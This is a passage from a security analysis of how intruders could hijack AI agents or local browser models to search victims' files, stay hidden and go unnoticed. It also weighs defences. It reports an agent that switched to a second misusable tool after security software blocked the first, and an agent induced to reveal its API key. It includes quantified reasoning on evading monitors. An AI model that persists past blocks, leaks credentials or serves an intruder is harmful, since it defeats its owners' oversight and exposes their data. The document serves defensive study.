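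Chrome's model scored an F1 of 0.92 for detecting whether an Enron email contained any personal data. Most emails contain at least a name, so a high score is easy to reach. If 85% of the emails contained personal data, a program that flagged every email would also score 0.92. Fleshman and Lucas don't give the actual share. They also took the correct answers from another automatic detector, so the score measures how often two programs agree. When the task was limited to contact details, financial data and government identifiers, F1 fell to 0.74.

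The simulated operation with the encrypted archive comes closer to targeting by intent. With an open-ended goal of recovering credentials, the model completed the operation in 60% of trials. It carried out individual steps reliably but planned badly, and sometimes failed to use a credential it had already found. With a numbered plan and a running checklist, it succeeded in 82% of trials (41 of 50).

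The 60% open-goal success rate is the better guide to targeting by intent, since the plan told the model what to look for and where. Fleshman and Lucas don't say how many open-goal trials they ran, so the size of the gap between the two rates is uncertain. They ran 50 trials with a plan, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. In two of the nine failures with a plan, the model found the right file but copied the wrong one, and in the other seven it ran out of steps after misreading the password.

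### When real targets are rare

In the simulated operation, one file in five was a target, and in the 500-file test, one in two was. On a real disk, perhaps one file in thousands would be a target, and the same model would then do much worse.

The reason is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless files that the model flags. Fleshman and Lucas state that the set with decoys was balanced. If the set with ordinary files was balanced too, it had 250 files with credentials and 250 without. The model flagged about 233 of the files with credentials. These made up 90% of everything it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 26 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The same calculation for the set with decoys gives about 50%.

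Now suppose an intruder searches 100,000 ordinary files, of which 50 contain credentials. The model finds about 46 of the 50, but it also flags about 10% of the other 99,950, which is some 10,000 false alarms. In general,

precision = rπ ÷ [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of files that are real targets, known as the base rate. With r at 0.93, f at 0.103 and π at 0.0005, precision is about 0.4%. Only about one flagged file in 220 would contain a credential. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 86 hours to check them all.

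The search would also be slow. At 1.4 seconds per file, the speed Fleshman and Lucas measured with a graphics processor, searching 100,000 files would take about 39 hours. Without a graphics processor, at 3.7 seconds per file, it would take more than four days. Long files would take longer because they need more than one request. A 39-hour search has a 92% chance of finishing before defenders notice the intruder if they take 20 days on average, but almost no chance if they take four hours.

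Carlini and colleagues' search of a million web images shows the same effect with real data. The model flagged 210 images as financially sensitive, and a manual check confirmed 12. It wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but sensitive images were so rare that 94% of those it flagged were false positives. At about one cent per image, the search cost $10,000, or more than $800 for each confirmed image.

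Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's errors matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds when most alarms are genuine or take almost no effort to check, but not for an intruder who has to open 220 files to find one password.

A stronger model or a quick first filter greatly changes the result. The table uses invented figures for both. The stronger model has the same recall and speed but wrongly flags only one harmless file in 1,000. The filter narrows the search to 2,000 files, including 45 of the 50 targets.

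| Search | Targets found | False alarms | Flagged files that are real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's model on every file | 46 | About 10,000 | 0.4% | 39 hours |
| Stronger model on every file | 46 | About 100 | 32% | 39 hours |
| Chrome's model after a filter | 42 | About 200 | 17% | 47 minutes |

The filter works well here because credentials tend to be in certain kinds of file. But it has to use names, types or patterns, since a filter that sorted files by meaning would be as slow as the model. It could therefore discard material that only a search by meaning would find, such as the Enron phone call, and an intruder looking for that kind of material needs a better model.

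### Copying the data out instead

An intruder can copy everything from the victim's machine and have their own model search it later, with no deadline and no need for the victim's agent.

Attackers often use AI to search data by meaning. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and a group of criminals took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers used Claude to sort stolen private data by intelligence value. SentinelOne expects the more advanced criminal gangs to eventually run models themselves by default.

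Some gangs claim to have such systems already. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes research by the security company Positive Technologies. It reports that a group called TITAN says its own AI sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen documents in under an hour and calculates the largest ransom the victim could pay. If the documents were all plain text, the system would have to read almost 50 million tokens a second, so either it skips most of the data or the group is exaggerating.

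For the documents on one computer, copying them to be read by an outside model is usually better than having Chrome's model read them. If the 100,000 files hold 20 kilobytes of text each, sending all two gigabytes at 50 megabits per second takes a little over five minutes, while Chrome's model would need 39 hours to read them. At the rates in AISI's cost estimates, having an outside model read the text, about 500 million tokens, would cost about $6 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $425 with Claude Opus 4.6.

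The volume matters more when the target is a whole company, because five terabytes would take more than nine days to send over the same connection. Fleshman and Lucas point out that if the model works on the victim's machine, only a small result has to leave the network. Carlini and colleagues note that sending documents out slows an attacker down and gives defenders a better chance of noticing.

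But an agent that has to read everything first doesn't solve this problem. Chrome's model reads 20 kilobytes every 1.4 seconds, or about 14 kilobytes a second, which is more than 400 times slower than the connection could send data. It would need about 11 years to read five terabytes of such files. A large model working in parallel would be much faster, but it might reach the victim's usage limit before finishing.

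The agent has an advantage if it can search without reading everything. Many workplace assistants search an index of documents that the company's software has built in advance. An intruder could ask the assistant a question and within seconds get an answer drawn from terabytes of files, with only a few paragraphs leaving the network. The assistant can also sometimes reveal what's in a file that the intruder can't copy. Pen Test Partners got the contents of a file from SharePoint's assistant after every other way of opening or downloading it had failed.

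### What the agent already knows

An agent may also have information about the company that makes the search easier. Suppose an intruder wants the papers for a planned merger that staff only ever call "Harbour". An outside model with 100,000 copied files would have to work out that "Harbour" is a merger and not a building project. The victim's agent may have helped write the papers and may already have their location, a single folder of 200 files.

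Like a filter, this knowledge raises the base rate. If one file in the folder is the target, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces about 20 false alarms instead of 10,000. Unlike a filter by name or type, it doesn't exclude documents that look ordinary. But an intruder can often copy the agent's stored conversations and give them to an outside model, so hijacking the agent keeps this advantage only when the knowledge is stored in an online service that the intruder can't copy.

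An attacker with access to 10,000 computers could copy two gigabytes from each, but would then have to store 20 terabytes and pay about $60,000 to have DeepSeek V4-Pro read it all. The victims' own agents would read the files for free, but many victims don't have one. If the rates GitGuardian found in the Nx attack still held, a third of the computers would have an agent and about a quarter of those agents would do the reading, so the attacker would get results from roughly 860 computers.

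## Whether the attacker becomes harder to see, and what limits the gain

Attackers may also be harder to notice when the victim's agent does the work, because the victim's company trusts the agent and its actions may look like ordinary work. But the agent keeps records, and it often depends on an account that the AI company can suspend.

### Hiding behind a trusted program

Coding agents already do many of the things intruders do. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines one week of alerts in June 2026 from the security company's Windows software, in which apparently harmless agents set off rules written for intruders. Measured by number of machines, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56% of the blocked activity. One agent decrypted a browser's stored login data while automating the browser. Another tried to download an installer from a legitimate site using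 a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. When Sophos' software blocked it, the agent switched to a second such tool. Sophos notes that this persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

The percentages are shares of the alerts, so they don't show how often an agent triggers an alert. Sophos calls the data a first, short look and says the shift is "not large yet".

The rules block an action regardless of who ordered it, so hijacking an agent doesn't get an intruder past them. The intruder gains if defenders relax the rules or stop investigating the alerts. Sophos had already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, because agents kept setting it off. Suppose a company's agents cause 200 harmless alerts a week and its analysts have time to investigate one in ten. A hijacked agent that causes one more alert has about a 10% chance of being investigated. If it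 keeps trying after each failure and causes five, the chance rises to 41%.

Elastic, another security company, finds such alerts hard to investigate because the agent carries its maker's digital signature, but the programs it starts can look like a serious attack. On one Mac, programs running under Claude Code opened a temporary tunnel to the internet and set software to restart automatically. Elastic's software still recorded these actions, so the difficulty was in interpreting them.

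Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why behaviour alone is a poor guide. They describe a program by its behaviour β, such as the connections it opens and the commands it runs, and its identity ι, such as its name and the online service it contacts. Two programs with the same β but different ι are "behavioural twins". If a detector f uses only behaviour, then

β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

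so it must flag both twins or neither. In a small test on one workstation, two rules based on behaviour flagged every harmless twin of an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checks identity, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

Their detector can find agents, but detecting that one has been hijacked is harder. A hijacked agent differs in who gives it instructions and why, but it is still the same program contacting the same service, so both β and ι may match its normal use.

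An intruder could be much harder to detect when acting through an agent that defenders trust. In the earlier example of an agent that runs 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, cutting the risk of an alarm from 0.001 to 0.0002 per command would raise the chance of finishing undetected from 26% to 63%. The 0.0002 figure is invented. To find the real one, researchers would have to run the same commands through a trusted agent and through a script, with the same analysts monitoring both.

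### Cloud-hosted agents and local models

Who else can notice a hijacking depends partly on where the model runs.

| | Model on an AI company's servers | Model on the victim's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who can observe its use | The AI company, the account's owner, and anyone monitoring the network or machine | Only someone monitoring the machine |
| Who can shut it off | The AI company, the owner or a network administrator | Whoever administers the machine |
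| Evidence elsewhere | Usage figures, bills and any requests the AI company has kept | None, unless the machine sends its logs elsewhere |

Someone monitoring the network can usually tell that a machine contacted an AI service, but encryption hides the request. The AI company can read the request but may not know whether it came from an employee or an intruder.

A local model gives defenders fewer ways to stop or detect an attacker. Fleshman and Lucas point out that Chrome's built-in model has no key to cancel and no AI company monitoring it for abuse. Once the model is on the machine, there is also no network traffic to block, and their trials produced none for a defender to observe. Windows' security software flagged one version of their program because its ability to capture the screen and move the mouse resembled a known attack toolkit, but it missed a simpler version. An intruder who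 only wants the model to read files leaves even less to detect.

Fleshman and Lucas suggest watching for browsers started by scripts, scripts communicating with a browser on the same machine, and copies of the model in unexpected places. They haven't tested these signals on production logs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high at a software company, where programmers routinely use scripts to test websites. The signals also fit an attacker who brings software to drive a bare model. An intruder who hijacks a complete local agent might produce none of them, because the agent's own software would start the model in the usual way.

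Regular checks can also miss short periods of use. Canale and Soulis's detector is designed to run every hour, and in their tests about one scan in three found an agent that worked only intermittently. At that rate, several days of scans are enough to learn which agents a company has, but an intruder may need to use an agent only once.

### How long misuse goes unnoticed

An AI company can suspend an account only after somebody notices the misuse, which can take weeks. Most of the detailed cases from 2025 and 2026 involve stolen keys or attackers' own accounts, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when an intruder hijacks an agent on its owner's machine.

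METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes a case that began with an agent (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server, and a flaw in the software around them exposed them to the internet for several days. An attacker got one agent to reveal the key it used to access an AI company's models, then used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, although the AI company had given METR the credits for free. METR eventually realised that the increase in usage didn't come from its own evaluations, and alerted the AI company.

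METR says the delay happened because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange errors, and its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the AI company had rejected for exceeding usage limits. The credits were also free, so spending had no natural limit. The attacker needed the agent only long enough to get the key.

Paying customers may first learn of the misuse from their bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who found a $25,000 charge for usage he hadn't authorised. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud. But only heavy use stands out on a bill. Having Claude Opus 4.6 read the 100,000 files in the earlier example would cost about $425, less than 2% of what the architect was charged.

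Anthropic describes one attacker who used a customer's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and another who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The second attacker rotated between keys so that the requests would blend in with their owners' requests. Anthropic lists this cover among the main benefits of stolen access, because the activity appears to come from the customer. It disrupted both campaigns, but doesn't say in its accounts how the misuse was discovered or whether the customers noticed first.

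AI companies can also find misuse without a customer's help. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to identify the 832 banned accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. The total doesn't show how many hijacked agents Anthropic caught or how many it missed.

In another case, the warning came from a victim's network. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used an OpenAI service to relay the attacker's commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, Microsoft's investigators found it in July 2025, after the intruders had been in the network for several months. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that the attacker had apparently used. The case shows that an AI company can cut off a service that malware depends on, but since the account was probably the attacker's own, it doesn't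 show how quickly the company would notice a hijacked customer.

None of these cases shows how long a hijacked agent on its owner's machine goes undiscovered. It might take longer to notice than a stolen key, because the requests would come from the usual computer and software. It might take less time if the owner finds a strange conversation in the agent's history. Even an owner who discovered the hijacking after three weeks would be too late to stop most short jobs.

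### What each defence removes, and what it costs

Narrow permissions limit the extra authority an intruder can gain. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, the company gave its agent broad access "to reduce friction", and tighter permissions bring that friction back. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them must pass each payment to a person, and someone must update its permissions when its job changes. The Directorate also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an intruder could then keep using access the company has withdrawn. Checking every request prevents this, but it slows the agent and may stop its work if the checking service fails.

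Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen authority lasts. CyberScoop reports that the Directorate and its partner agencies recommend them for every agent. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* found that most login tokens of one common type lasted between a few minutes and an hour, though malware can steal refresh tokens too. One collection of stolen data contained 1,843 unexpired tokens when it came out in August 2026. For legitimate users, short lifetimes can mean more frequent logins and overnight jobs that stop halfway.

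Requiring human approval for an action stops an intruder from using the agent to carry it out quickly and unattended. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and the system's designers to decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, an intruder might persuade it that a large payment was routine. Approving 40 payments a day at two minutes each would take staff 80 minutes. Reviewing only the four largest would take eight minutes, but an intruder could then make smaller payments without approval.

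An agent that stores less history gives an intruder less context. Rubín recommends keeping passwords and keys out of conversations, and says developers should keep as little sensitive information on the machine as possible. But an agent without a project's history is less useful, because its owner has to explain the project again.

Deleting history can also destroy evidence. Oesch and colleagues want organisations to log each request to a model, the response, who made the request and when. They also suggest alerts for unusual request volumes or working hours. A company can keep the evidence by sending the records to a separate system before deleting the local copy, but that system then holds everyone's conversations. Employees lose privacy, and an intruder who breaks into it gets far more than one agent's memory.

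Canale and Soulis protect privacy by having their detector ignore the content of conversations. When it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't block anything. A false alarm still interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. Ignoring content also makes hijacking harder to detect, because the content of a request may be the only sign that an approved agent is working for an intruder.

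The simplest control for local models is to remove them. Fleshman and Lucas tested four settings that organisations can impose on Chrome. Two made the model unavailable, which also disabled the browser's AI features and any internal applications that depend on them. The other two blocked only one way of controlling the model and also disrupted programmers' tools. None of the four was on by default. Fleshman and Lucas also suggest that browsers tell users when the model is running, as they do for the camera, and report its use to administrators. This would preserve the features, though staff would still have to read the reports.

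### Which controls survive a takeover

An intruder with full control of the user's account can often change the agent's settings, approve its requests and delete its local history. An intruder with administrator rights can also interfere with the machine's security software. Canale and Soulis accept that a determined local administrator can defeat any detector on the machine.

| Control | Intruder controls the user's account | Intruder controls the whole machine |
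|---|---|---|
| Folder limits and approval prompts that the user can change | Fails | Fails |
| Settings and security software that only an administrator can change | Usually works | May fail |
| Permissions that an online service enforces | Works | Works |
| Approval by another person on another device | Works | Works |
| Logs already stored on a separate server | Survive | Survive |

The last three still work because the intruder would have to break into another system or deceive another person to defeat them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* recommends sending logs to a central store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. CISA (2025) gives similar advice and recommends that the logs include logins, commands and network connections. An intruder who controls the machine can still stop it from sending new entries or make it send false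 ones, though a sudden gap in the logs can alert anyone watching for it.

An online service can enforce a limit without knowing who is instructing the agent, which is both the strength and the weakness of this kind of control. The service rejects a payment above the limit even if the intruder has completely fooled the agent, but it accepts any payment below the limit. If L is the most an agent can pay out in a day and t is the number of days before someone stops the intruder, then

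maximum loss = L × t

With a $2,000 daily limit and the 14-day median that Mandiant found, an intruder could steal up to $28,000. A $500 limit would reduce that to $7,000, but staff would have to pay more invoices themselves.

A control on another system offers little protection if the agent has permission to change that control. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an employee who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, although the employee doesn't. Matsuoka warns that if the agent's account can alter backups, the company may be unable to recover its data, or may restore the agent's tampered memory along with everything else. Logs and backups therefore need to be under an account that the agent can't use.

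The order of the clean-up also matters, because if a company issues new keys to a machine the intruder still controls, the intruder may get those keys too. Anthropic describes malware that stayed on victims' devices and stole each new login after the old one was reset. Rubín therefore advises victims to end the agent's sessions and replace its keys from a clean device.
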